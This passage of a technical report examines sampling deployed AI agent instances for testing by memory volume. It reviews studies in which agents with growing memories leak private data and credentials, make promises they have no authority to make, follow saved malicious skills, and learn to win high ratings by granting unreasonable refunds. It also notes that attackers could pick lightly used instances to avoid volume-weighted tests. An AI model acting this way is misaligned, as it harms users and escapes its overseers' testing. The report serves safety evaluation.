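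Xu and colleagues found that the failure gets worse as the number of earlier tasks grows. Having done more tasks is therefore associated with success while the tools stay the same, but with failure after they change. A tester who knows only that an instance has had 5,000 interactions can't tell which to expect. The date of the last tool change might be more informative.

Capability tests could have the same problem. If a developer tests a heavily used instance with tools slightly different from the ones it uses at work, the instance may repeat its old habits and score below its real ability. Xu and colleagues did not study this, but the calendar case suggests that testers should copy an instance's working environment as well as its memory.

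The content of a single entry can also matter a lot. Researchers often write an agent's history themselves instead of having it do earlier tasks. Xu and colleagues found that most of the harm from such a history disappears if it includes one step where the agent checks the interface, because the agent copies the check along with the rest.

### Equal volumes with different contents

A memory can help with a task only if it contains something relevant, and memories of the same size can differ greatly in how much relevant information they hold. Suppose one instance has 100,000 tokens of notes, mostly about deliveries, of which 1 percent are useful for a programming test, and another has 10,000 tokens, of which half are useful. The second instance has five times as much useful text, but sampling by stored tokens makes the first ten times as likely to be selected.

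Shen and colleagues tried to measure this difference. Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable something is, in this case the agent's output. They defined the information gain from a piece of context as

information gain = entropy of the output given the question − entropy of the output given the question and the context.

On mathematical problems, lessons the agent retrieved for their relevance gave an average gain of 172.2, compared with 97.2 for lessons picked at random, and they gave the larger gain on 76 percent of the problems. Because the random lessons also gave a substantial gain, the measure must capture something besides relevance, perhaps the style all the lessons share. An agent can also become more certain of its output without being right more often.

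Wu and colleagues' results suggest the same. They used 2,000 practice tasks each for HotpotQA and a set of science and engineering questions. The agent gained 14.6 points on the first and 2.5 on the second, but an AI judge scored the second, so the two scales differ. Across their four benchmarks, the gain was larger where the practice tasks were more similar to the test tasks, with a correlation of 0.89, but four benchmarks are too few to make this strong evidence.

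The form of the memory also matters. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues scored their household agent with partial credit for completed steps. It averaged 45.0 with no memory, 36.0 when it stored complete records of its successes, and 58.9 with the full system of condensed rules and procedures. The complete records were presumably longer than the condensed ones, so ranking the two memories by token count could well have placed the less useful one higher.

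An agent may end up with a different memory if it does the same tasks in a different order. Ren and colleagues ran their agent five times on the basic tasks, shuffling them each time, and its partial-credit scores ranged from 53.3 to 73.3, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Going from no memory to a limit of 50 experiences raised the score on these tasks by only slightly more, 7.7 points. But all five scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each run used few tasks and that much of the spread is due to chance.

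Reading the memories may give testers only a weak indication of how much they help. Shen and colleagues scored each set of retrieved lessons for relevance and diversity combined, then compared the scores with how much the lessons helped on each problem. The correlation was 0.25, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. Success on a single problem depends a lot on luck, so the score might be better at predicting an agent's average over many problems. Still, if the retrieved text predicts so little, the total number of stored tokens probably predicts less.

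### Testing an agent with and without its memory

The most direct way to measure what a memory adds is to run each test task twice, once with the agent's accumulated memory (the stateful run) and once with its memory empty (the reset run). The model, tools and instructions stay the same, so any difference between the runs comes from the memory or from chance.

U-Mem uses this comparison to judge its own entries. For questions with a definite answer, the score is

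(1 if correct with the memory, otherwise 0) − (1 if correct without it, otherwise 0).

If a question is so easy that the agent gets it right with or without the memory, the score is zero. If the memory causes the agent to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right, the score is −1.

Matching the tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Cao and colleagues' agent failed 62 of the 150 BFCL-V3 tasks without memory and 47 with it. The memory fixed 17 failures and caused 2 new ones. If the two counts had come from separate sets of 150 tasks, the 10-percentage-point difference would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, and chance might explain it. Because both runs used the same tasks, the standard error is about 2.8 points, which makes chance a poor explanation.

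All instances in a fleet share a base model. If they also have the same tools and instructions, one set of reset runs on a common test can serve for all of them. Otherwise, each setup needs its own. Suppose heavy users, whose instances have larger memories, tend to pay for the ability to run code. Their instances would do better on programming tests even with empty memories, and without reset runs a tester could easily conclude that the larger memories had made them more capable.

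A single comparison of an agent with and without memory is valid only for the environment in which it was run. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, when documentation was incomplete, such a comparison would have shown that experience added 37 points if the tools had stayed the same and subtracted 40 points if they had changed.

### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all of these experiments measure success at ordinary work, such as answering questions, solving mathematical problems and scheduling meetings. None of them tests a dangerous capability. Lessons about shopping websites might add nothing to an agent's ability to break into a computer network. Dangerous capabilities might instead grow with general experience, much as ordinary ones do, but these results can't show whether that happens.

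The researchers also chose how much experience each agent got. This isolates the effect of memory, because nothing else differs between the agents. In a fleet, however, the amount of experience, the kind of work, the tools and the quality of the feedback all depend on the customer. Many of the experiments gave the agent correct answers or a reliable signal of success, which a deployed instance may rarely get. The amount of experience could therefore predict capability less well in a fleet than in the laboratory. It could also predict capability better, for example if customers keep using the instances that work well and abandon the others.

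Most of the models were small or old by current standards. Stronger models might have less to learn from such practice, but Wu and colleagues' results show no simple pattern. On HotpotQA, the gain was 14.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.2 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B and 9.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started from the highest score of the three.

Finally, the curves show average scores, but testers looking for instances over the threshold need to know how much scores vary among instances with the same volume. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent, and heavily used instances average 52 percent while lightly used ones average 38. If all scores are within 5 points of the average for their volume, no instance is over the threshold. If some differ from it by 25 points or more, some lightly used instances may be over the threshold. These could be the majority of over-threshold instances, since a fleet can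 have a hundred times as many lightly used instances as heavily used ones.

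## Experiments on whether more memory makes an agent less safe

An agent can become less safe without becoming more capable. Suppose a medical practice's assistant has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and includes details from them in its reply. This can happen even if nobody attacks the system and every note is accurate. In experiments reported in *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that such mistakes usually become more common as an agent's memory grows. Their finding is the strongest support so far for sampling instances by volume.

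### The same requests at every memory size

Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test requests fixed and changed only the agent's memory. Counting an agent's mistakes over several months would not isolate the effect of memory, because the agent's work changes too. In one real company mailbox, violations accumulated even for an agent with no memory.

The experiments used two generated streams of about 4,000 harmless emails, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, and real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. For each memory design, the researchers replayed the first 200 emails, froze the memory and gave the agent 40 fixed requests, called probes. The agent could read its memory but not add to it, so earlier probes could not affect later ones. The researchers then cleared everything and repeated the process with the first 400 emails and the same 40 probes, and so on.

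The same model also answered each probe without memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. Unsafe answers included leaks of private information and promises the agent had no authority to make.

The rate of memory-induced violations usually rose as the replayed history got longer. On the two synthetic streams, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for memory designs that search the whole history for related entries. With a short-term memory, which favours recent entries, it stayed flat, often at 0.1 to 0.2. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, but the designs ranked in the same order.

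Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether the order of the emails mattered by shuffling them while keeping the amount the same. The upward trend stayed largely intact when they shuffled blocks of 50 emails. It also persisted when they shuffled every email separately, although the rate dropped a lot for one design that organises its memory as a tree. They concluded that the stored content is the main cause and the order is secondary. This supports using volume, since a count of interactions ignores their order.

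A broad search is risky because it can reach entries from unrelated contexts. Summaries are also risky. In one example, an agent handled two emails about severance pay, one for £15,000 and one for £25,000, and stored a summary giving the range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

Like task success, though, the rate can't stay proportional to volume for long. If it were proportional, a rate of 0.5 after 2,000 interactions would imply a rate of 0.05 after 200.

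### How far to trust the rates

These rates are weak evidence of how often deployed agents go wrong. Most come from probes that Al-Tawaha and colleagues picked because at least one memory design had failed on them in a pilot. On randomly chosen requests, they found the same upward trend but lower rates.

The automated judge also reported too many memory-induced violations. In an audit of 855 pairs of answers, it labelled 161 violations as memory-induced, and a human annotator agreed with only 81. The judge missed none that the annotator found, so the published rates are probably too high. For the registrar stream, the annotator accepted only 29 percent of the labels.

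Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rate equally at every memory size and so can't create a false trend. This seems right for the largest group of errors, in which the judge treated normal office procedure as a violation. The argument is less convincing for another group, in which the judge mistook a person's own records for someone else's. With a longer history, the agent has more of that person's records to retrieve, so the judge has more chances to make this mistake.

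Their second experiment avoided this problem because it needed no judge. It used agents that can use a computer's files and command line, on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. Such an agent might write itself a note on how to check that a service is running, then follow the note in a later session and expose a password. The researchers placed unique strings in the credential files and searched for them in the agent's answers, the files it wrote and its log of tool calls.

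The researchers kept the agent's own note the same and surrounded it with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated conversations with developers. Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at a violation rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, though with only 20 probes, that is a difference of four failures. No agent warned that it was doing something unsafe.

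Since the dangerous note was present at every length, the extra text must have made the agents more likely to follow it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence in a longer memory, and that routine talk about configurations makes handling credentials seem ordinary. The added conversations lengthened the memory and also contained this routine talk, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

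### When harmless experience leads to harmful actions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents experience of harmless tasks only, then tested them with harmful requests. To check whether length alone made the agent less safe, they ran a control test in which they removed the retrieved experience and expanded the agent's instructions to the same length. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out.

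| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the experience seems to be responsible. The control is imperfect because the longer instructions also spelled out the agent's constraints, which may have made it more careful. The finding that length mattered little also doesn't contradict the result for tool-using agents, whose memories grew by up to 20,000 tokens, because Zhao and colleagues' agents retrieved only three entries at a time.

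Annotators examined the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved memory entries that described how to do something, such as opening a container and placing an object in it, but contained nothing about when to refuse. In a simulated household, though, 18 to 39 percent of the cases, depending on the model, arose because the agent had learned from memory to format its output correctly. Those agents had probably looked safe before partly because they could not complete the task, so a gain in capability would be measured as a loss of safety.

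The number of stored entries was a weak guide to risk after the first few tasks. When agents added to their memories as they worked, the share of harmful requests they carried out rose sharply at first and then levelled off. In the longest run, with Qwen3-32B, that share went from about 52 percent to just over 55 percent across more than 800 steps. Sampling in proportion to step count would make an agent at step 800 a hundred times as likely to be selected as one at step 8, although its risk would be at most about 1.06 times the risk at the start.

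The number of entries the agent read for each task mattered more consistently. In the household, agents that retrieved seven or nine entries did worse throughout than agents that retrieved one or three. An operator sets that number, and it can't be determined from a count of stored entries.

Some memory entries make an agent safer. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and controlled what the agent stored from them. When it stored only successful completions of the harmful tasks, it became steadily less safe. When it stored refusals, alone or with completions, its unsafe behavior rose much less, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks. Of two instances that had handled the same number of harmful requests, one could therefore be safer and the other less safe than an instance that had seen none.

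### One rewarded mistake

Safety can also collapse suddenly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

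This experiment used one simulated agent and ten test requests, so the exact round means little. Shao and colleagues also found this mechanism, using 40 short histories they wrote of past actions and ratings in sales, service, medicine and finance. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the highly rated habit against someone's interests in more than 60 percent of the cases, but never did so without the histories. In one case, a medical agent that had earned good ratings for reassuring people suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

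A sudden collapse might seem to count against volume weighting, but this depends on how common the triggering events are. Suppose every interaction has the same small chance p of leaving an entry that makes the agent unsafe, and that the entry stays. The chance that an instance is unsafe after n interactions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the three groups in the invented fleet from earlier, this gives:

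| Use | Interactions each | Unsafe if p is 1 in 10,000 | Unsafe if p is 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 5,000 | 39% | nearly 100% |
| Moderate | 400 | 3.9% | nearly 100% |
| Light | 10 | 0.1% | 40% |

If triggers are rare, risk is nearly proportional to volume, so sampling by interactions works very well for directing tests to the instances most likely to be unsafe. A heavily used instance is 500 times as likely to be selected as a light one and about 390 times as likely to be unsafe. If triggers are common, the heavy instance is only 2.5 times as likely to be unsafe, because nearly every instance encounters a trigger early. The early rise and plateau in Zhao and colleagues' experiments look more like the common-trigger case.

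The formula also assumes that every customer's work is equally risky, which is unlikely. An agent that handles refunds has many chances to learn that generosity is rewarded, while one that sorts log files may have none.

Feedback can matter more than the number of rounds. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, filled agents' memories with a mixture of correct and subtly misleading entries. Each agent then answered three related questions in a row, storing each answer before the next question. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 108 sets of questions in areas such as health and finance.

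| Model | No feedback, round 1 → 3 | Biased feedback, round 1 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.2 → 89.8 | 86.1 → 94.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 84.2 → 79.6 | 84.2 → 84.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.9 → 76.9 | 76.9 → 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0 → 81.0 | 85.0 → 89.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.0 → 81.0 | 83.0 → 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 → 91.7 | 87.0 → 94.0 |

Without feedback, the extra entries had no consistent effect. With biased feedback, the rate rose for every model, though only slightly for one. Each rate has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, so the fact that all the rates rose is more informative than any single change. In a second set of tests, where agents used software tools to carry out tasks, the rate rose for all six models even without feedback.

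The rates were high from the start because Xie and colleagues had deliberately contaminated the memories. Adding both a safety instruction and a tool for correcting the memory cut Qwen3-235B's first-round rate on the questions from 76.9 to 20.4 percent. The memory began with the same entries with and without these additions, so its volume did not cause the reduction.

### Three tasks and a saved procedure

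Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as skills in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address whenever someone commits code, and to save the script as the team's standard. Weeks later, another user asks for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project. The agent finds and follows the saved skill, and the private settings leak again, although the second request was innocent.

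Each of the 25 test sequences began with nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, in alternating blocks of three. The researchers then started a new session with three more harmless tasks. Only the skill library carried over from task to task, so if the agent did more harm in the new session than an agent without saved skills would, the extra harm had to come from a saved skill.

The experiment covered 21 combinations of agents and methods for writing skills, all on the same underlying model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 then caused harm there. With every agent, the EvoSkill method led to harm in about 25 to 31 percent of the new tasks, while SkillOpt led to none with any agent. With one agent, SkillOpt had written unsafe skills that applied very broadly, but the agent never retrieved them.

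Every combination had received the same tasks, so using the number of past tasks as the size measure would have given all 21 the same chance of selection, although their rates of harm ranged from zero to almost a third. Counting unsafe skills would not have worked well either, because a skill does harm only if the agent retrieves and follows it. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish permission to store an item from the item's authority to steer later decisions.

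For two of the combinations, Mao and colleagues varied the number of malicious tasks. Harm in the new session averaged 16.0 percent with no malicious tasks, 35.3 percent after three and 41.3 percent after nine. The 19-point increase after the first three is large enough to take seriously, but the later 6-point increase amounts to nine tasks out of 150 and could be chance. The 16.0 percent starting figure is also puzzling, because harm averaged only 1.5 percent across the combinations when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones. The levels may depend heavily on the two combinations chosen.

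The same three tasks also raised the share of new tasks the agents completed from 30.0 to 55.3 percent. A skill can make an agent both more useful and less safe, because it can contain a good procedure with one bad step. A customer who sees only the improvement has no reason to delete the skill.

This experiment is about attacks, while Al-Tawaha and Zhao and their colleagues studied ordinary use. An attacker needs only a few tasks and can choose which instance receives them. If attackers knew that testers sampled by volume, they would have reason to pick an instance with few interactions.

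### Changes to the weights

Shao and colleagues also studied further training, using two small models that set themselves coding problems and learned by solving them. They trained each model for 200 steps and tested its responses to harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, whereas the refund agent's had collapsed suddenly. For this kind of training, the number of steps was therefore a fairly good indicator of how much safety a model had lost.

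The decline happened even though the self-made problems contained nothing openly harmful. For one model, a short round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. Measuring an instance's risk by its total number of training examples would therefore count the safety examples as additional risk, even though they slightly reduced it.

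Training examples can affect a model's behaviour far beyond their subject. Shao and colleagues contrast their result with emergent misalignment, an earlier finding in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated areas. An adapter trained on such code could therefore be a greater concern than one trained on many more hospital records. Shao and colleagues followed continuous training and did not compare training sets of different sizes, so their curve can't be used to work out how few examples would change a model's behaviour. It therefore gives testers no reason to treat an adapter with a small training set as safe.

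### Comparing instances with different memories

Volume is most useful for comparing instances that share a memory design and do similar work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' fixed probes support this directly, since the rate usually rose with history when everything else stayed the same. But operators within one fleet can choose different memory systems, retrieval settings and rules for what to store, and when these differ, an instance with more history may well be safer than one with less.

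Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tried to predict violations before the agent answered. Their best predictor compared the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved entries. It caught about 97 percent of violations in the medical stream and 98 percent in the registrar stream, but it also raised many false alarms. A predictor that used only data about the retrieval, such as the age of the entries and their similarity to the request, did worse. This suggests that the content of a memory holds information about risk that retrieval data leave out, and a simple count of interactions leaves out even more.

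The number of interactions an instance has can be a reasonable sampling weight even if it poorly predicts how safe the instance is. Suppose one instance has a short-term memory and 4,000 interactions a month, and another searches its whole history and has 1,000. If 1 percent of the first instance's interactions and 2 percent of the second's involve a violation, the second is less safe per interaction, but the first causes 40 violations a month and the second causes 20. Sampling in proportion to interactions makes testers four times as likely to pick the first, which helps if they want to reduce total violations but not if they want to find the less safe instance.

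## What usage records show about adaptation volume

The experiments can't show how unevenly adaptation volume is spread across a real fleet, or how else heavy users differ from light ones. Since 2025, AI companies have published some figures on how unevenly people use their systems, and academic researchers have collected chat histories from volunteers.

### How unevenly people use AI

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT can keep a separate memory for each account, so an account with memory is an adapted instance.

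The 1,057 people had 179,057 conversations, an average of 169 each, but the median was only 75. A quarter of them had 24 or fewer, and a quarter had 208 or more. Given these quartiles, the top quarter had at least 55 percent of all the conversations, and the lighter half had at most 15 percent. Zaman and Hoque left out people who had sent ten messages or fewer, so use among all ChatGPT users is probably more uneven.

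Use at work is uneven too. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that a worker at the 95th percentile of ChatGPT use sends six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many about coding. These ratios don't give the share of messages that heavy users send. If message counts followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities, the top 5 percent of workers would send about 29 percent of all messages and 53 percent of those about coding.

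The gap for each of the six kinds of task that OpenAI lists is larger than the sixfold gap for messages overall. This probably means that different workers lead in different tasks. Testers who weighted by coding messages would then pick different instances from testers who weighted by all messages.

The spread also depends on what testers treat as one instance. A company at the 95th percentile sends only about twice as many messages per worker as the median company, because averaging over a workforce hides differences between workers. Company totals can differ far more. More than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's programming interface, and nearly 200 had passed 1 trillion. But an organisation can run many instances. The bank BBVA regularly uses more than 4,000 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that staff set up with their own instructions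 and documents, so a total for the whole bank would give testers little information about any one of them.

### What an uneven spread does to the sample

If every instance had the same number of interactions, PPS sampling would be the same as uniform sampling, and the counts would be no help. At the other extreme, suppose a fleet of 1,000 instances has a million interactions, and 20 instances handle 800,000 of them while the other 980 handle about 204 each. With 60 selections, the sampling interval is 16,667 interactions. The 20 large instances have 40,000 interactions each, so they are all certainty items, and the testers would hardly need a sampling method to choose them. About 48 of the 60 selections fall in these 20, so the testers examine only about 32 different instances, the 20 large ones and about 12 small ones. Each small instance has a 1.2 percent chance of selection.

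Zaman and Hoque's users fall between these extremes. If testers made 60 selections from the 1,057 accounts, weighted by number of conversations, the sampling interval would be 2,984 conversations.

| Account | Conversations | Chance under PPS | Chance under uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 24 | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| Median | 75 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Upper quartile | 208 | 7.0% | 5.7% |

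An account would need about 40 times the median number of conversations to be a certainty item. The lighter half of the accounts would get at most nine of the 60 selections, compared with about 30 under uniform sampling. With usage this uneven, weighting by volume changes the sample a lot, so it matters whether conversations are the right thing to count.

### Different counts, different rankings

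In an invented example, a hotel uses its instance for tens of thousands of short chats about bookings, a law firm uploads an archive of old contracts and asks long questions about them, and a chemistry lab trains an adapter on 400 worked examples and uses it occasionally.

| Instance | Interactions | Tokens processed | Tokens stored | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 40,000 | 12 million | 2,000 | 0 |
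| Law firm | 600 | 30 million | 25 million | 0 |
| Laboratory | 900 | 6 million | 15,000 | 400 |

Each count gives a different order, as it did for the freight company, the software team and the hospital. The law firm ranks last by interactions but first by tokens processed and tokens stored, and it uploaded most of its stored text in one afternoon.

If the columns were simply added together, the law firm's 25 million stored tokens would far outweigh the laboratory's 400 examples. Testers would first have to decide how many stored tokens one training example is worth, and they can't work that out from the counts.

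Message counts and token counts also differ in company data. According to OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, companies at the 95th percentile use 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical companies, up from twice as many a year earlier. The number of messages explains only 36 percent of that gap, which implies that these companies send about 1.6 to 1.9 times as many messages per worker as typical ones, depending on how one splits the gap. OpenAI attributes the rest to more complex work, in which people supply more context and get longer outputs.

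Accounts with many conversations can also have no stored memories. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 memory entries, about one for every 25 conversations, all from 766 of the 1,057 users. The other 291 had none, possibly because some had switched memory off. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations each, and 15 of them had no memory entries. Testers could never select these accounts if they weighted by memory entries, but might often select them if they weighted by conversations.

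Users also have little control over how many entries they accumulate. In both studies, ChatGPT saved about 95 percent of entries without an explicit request to remember something. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed indirect requests. The count therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's rules for saving entries, which OpenAI can change for everybody.

### Memory that users delete, switch off or never see

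A user's choices can change either a count or what the instance has learned without changing the other. The table is based on OpenAI's help pages, including the one on saved memories and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | Saved chats | Stored memory | What later replies can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | Fewer | Same | Saved memories, including any from that chat |
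| Switches saved memory off | Same | Same | No saved memories |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Same | Original source remains | The same information, but less often |
| Deletes memory and turns it off | Same | Less | No memory |
| Uses a temporary chat | Same | Same | Existing memories, unless the user turns personalisation off |

An account with 5,000 conversations and memory switched off might behave much like the base model, but testers who counted conversations would treat it as one of the most adapted instances. Deleting old chats makes an account look lightly used even though its saved memories remain. Testers would therefore need the current memory settings as well as the counts.

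OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new memory system that the company began to introduce in June 2026. A background process combines information from many chats into one memory and revises it over time. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went there. Users can read a summary of the result, but it may leave out some of what the memory can use, so measuring adaptation by the length of the visible text could undercount it.

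The new system reached paying users in the United States first. During the rollout, two people with identical histories could have memories of very different lengths because they live in different countries. Zaman and Hoque's and Dash and colleagues' data come from the earlier system, which saved separate entries during conversations, so their entry counts may not apply to the new one.

A short memory can also overstate what a user said. Zaman and Hoque describe cases in which someone asked about a passing symptom and ChatGPT saved it as a continuing condition. It is less clear whether sensitive facts are more concentrated in memory than in chats. They classed 41 percent of memory entries as containing health information, compared with 21 percent of conversations, but gave 82 percent of the entries the lowest privacy-risk score. If instances are selected by stored tokens, condensing an instance's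 memory lowers its chance of selection even when nothing useful is lost.

### The Enron mailbox

Even with an accurate count, testers can misidentify why heavily used instances behave differently. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave an email agent one Enron employee's mailbox. The agent worked through 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001, and its safety violations accumulated along the way. Someone who looked only at this agent might conclude that its growing memory was making it less safe.

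But violations also mounted up for an agent with no memory. Enron was approaching collapse during those months, so email volume was surging and the subjects were becoming more sensitive.

For example, suppose an agent without memory makes an unsafe reply to 1 percent of routine emails and 5 percent of sensitive ones. If sensitive emails grow from a tenth of the mailbox to half of it, the agent's overall rate of unsafe replies rises from 1.4 to 3.0 percent, even though the agent has not changed.

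The agents with memory had more violations than the one without, and all of them handled the same emails in the same order, so this is reasonable evidence that memory did harm. It doesn't show that the harm grew with the amount of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted violations cumulatively, so even a constant difference in rates would produce a widening gap. Memory might also do more harm when the emails are sensitive, which would widen the gap further towards the end. The researchers called this comparison a realism check and used fixed test requests to isolate the effect of volume.

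Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a second factor changes along with the one under study and a simple comparison can't separate their effects. In the mailbox, the second factor was the date, and in a fleet it could be the type of customer.

### Heavy users differ from the start

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Most users of the service appeared on only a few days and a small minority on very many, so Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 people at each level of activity. The heaviest users, active on 26 days or more, differed from the lightest, active on ten days or fewer, in what they talked about:

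| Subject | Lightest users | Heaviest users |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% of conversations | 8.9% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Heavy users also wrote more complex messages and completed more of their tasks than light users. These differences were present from their first conversations and did not come mainly from practice. Over time, a typical user's messages became only 6 to 10 percent more complex, and task completion rose by at most 2 percent. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes.

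The completion figures are fairly weak evidence. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and two human annotators agreed with each other on only 62 percent of the conversations they checked. Many "incomplete" conversations had no real task, such as when the user only said hello. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion mainly as a sign of how concrete a request is. They found no such clear differences by activity in WildChat, a public collection of chats, but there they had to guess which conversations came from the same person.

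Heavy users can also differ in emotional use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that automated classifiers detected signs of emotional use more often among power users than among a control group. A small number of the power users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. If testers found that heavily used instances gave worse replies to people in distress, they would have to check whether volume was responsible or whether those instances had more such conversations.

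An instance's start date is another confounder. Older instances have had more time to accumulate interactions, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who joined Copilot later wrote more complex messages than those who joined earlier and accounted for most of the change in overall use. A low count could therefore come from a casual user or from a demanding one who joined recently.

Confounding matters less if testers only want to find capable instances. Suppose software companies use their instances heavily and fill the instances' memories with working code. Weighting by interactions would then lead testers to capable instances, even though the number of interactions isn't what made them capable. This weighting would stop working if the fleet gained many customers who use their instances heavily for undemanding tasks, such as hotels whose instances answer questions about breakfast.

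Some heavy users succeed more often because they ask better questions. Testers copy the instance with its memory but give it their own tasks, so the user's skill no longer affects the results. A strong link between volume and success in the logs could therefore be weak in the test results.

None of these usage studies tests deployed instances and compares their scores with how much each has adapted. OpenAI's enterprise data come closest. Workers who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, a measure of AI use, as those who reported saving none. But the time savings are workers' own estimates, and someone whose job suits AI would probably both use it more and save more time.

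A developer could measure the link directly by copying a few hundred instances with different volumes and giving each copy the same tests with and without its memory. It would need to compare customers who do similar work to avoid repeating the Enron problem. It would also need permission to run tests on private memories. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28 percent of the entries they studied, and they had those entries only because users chose to donate them.

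## Designs that keep volume weighting without relying on it

Testers usually won't know in advance whether adaptation volume is a good guide to which instances in their fleet to test. They can still use it if they set the selection chances so that a wrong guess does little harm.

### Half by volume, half evenly

The simplest protection is to toss a coin before each draw. On heads, the testers draw an instance in proportion to its interactions. On tails, they give every instance the same chance. An instance's chance in one draw is then

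p = ½ × (its interactions / all interactions) + ½ × (1 / number of instances).

In the invented fleet of 11,100 instances, a lightly used instance has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked when selection is weighted by volume, and a 1 in 11,100 chance when every instance is equally likely. Averaging the two gives a combined chance of about 1 in 20,000. The testers divide each result by the combined chance for that instance, whichever method the coin toss selected.

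The second term gives every instance a minimum chance of selection, however little anyone has used it. This limits how much one result can distort an estimate. With 60 draws by volume alone, drawing one light over-threshold instance adds 1,667 to the estimated count of over-threshold instances, but with the mixed design it adds 333. The first term similarly limits distortion of the estimated interaction-weighted share. Drawing a heavy over-threshold instance adds 3.3 percentage points to that share with the mixed design, compared with 92.5 under uniform sampling.

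The table compares 60 draws from that fleet using fair and unfair coins. The last two columns give the chance of catching at least one over-threshold instance of each kind.

| Chance of an even draw | Standard error, interaction-weighted share | Standard error, over-threshold instances | Heavy | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 points | 255 | 91% | 14% |
| 50% | 4.2 points | 186 | 79% | 26% |
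| 80% | 6.5 points | 157 | 48% | 36% |

The half-and-half design gives 3.0 points and 154 instances, fairly close to the better pure design on each target. It also does better than two separate samples of 30, which would give 4.3 points and 218 instances, because every draw counts towards both estimates.

Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling, and *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) credits it to Owen and Zhou (2000). *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) shows that if a fraction α of the draws comes from the plain distribution, no result can get more than 1/α times its plain weight, so an even split can at most double it. The same limit applies to the volume half. So as long as over-threshold instances are uncommon, neither standard error can be much more than 1.4 times that of the matching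 pure design, whatever the link between volume and capability.

The mix also makes a clean sample more informative. If all 60 draws are clean, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the interaction-weighted share and the instance share average at most 4.87 percent, so their sum is at most 9.74 percent. That limits the number of instances over the threshold to about 1,081, whereas 60 clean draws by volume would allow up to 4,870.

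The estimated count is still unreliable under this design, because its standard error of 186 is larger than the true count of 130. If one light instance is far more capable than all the others, 60 draws have a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

### The largest and the newest instances

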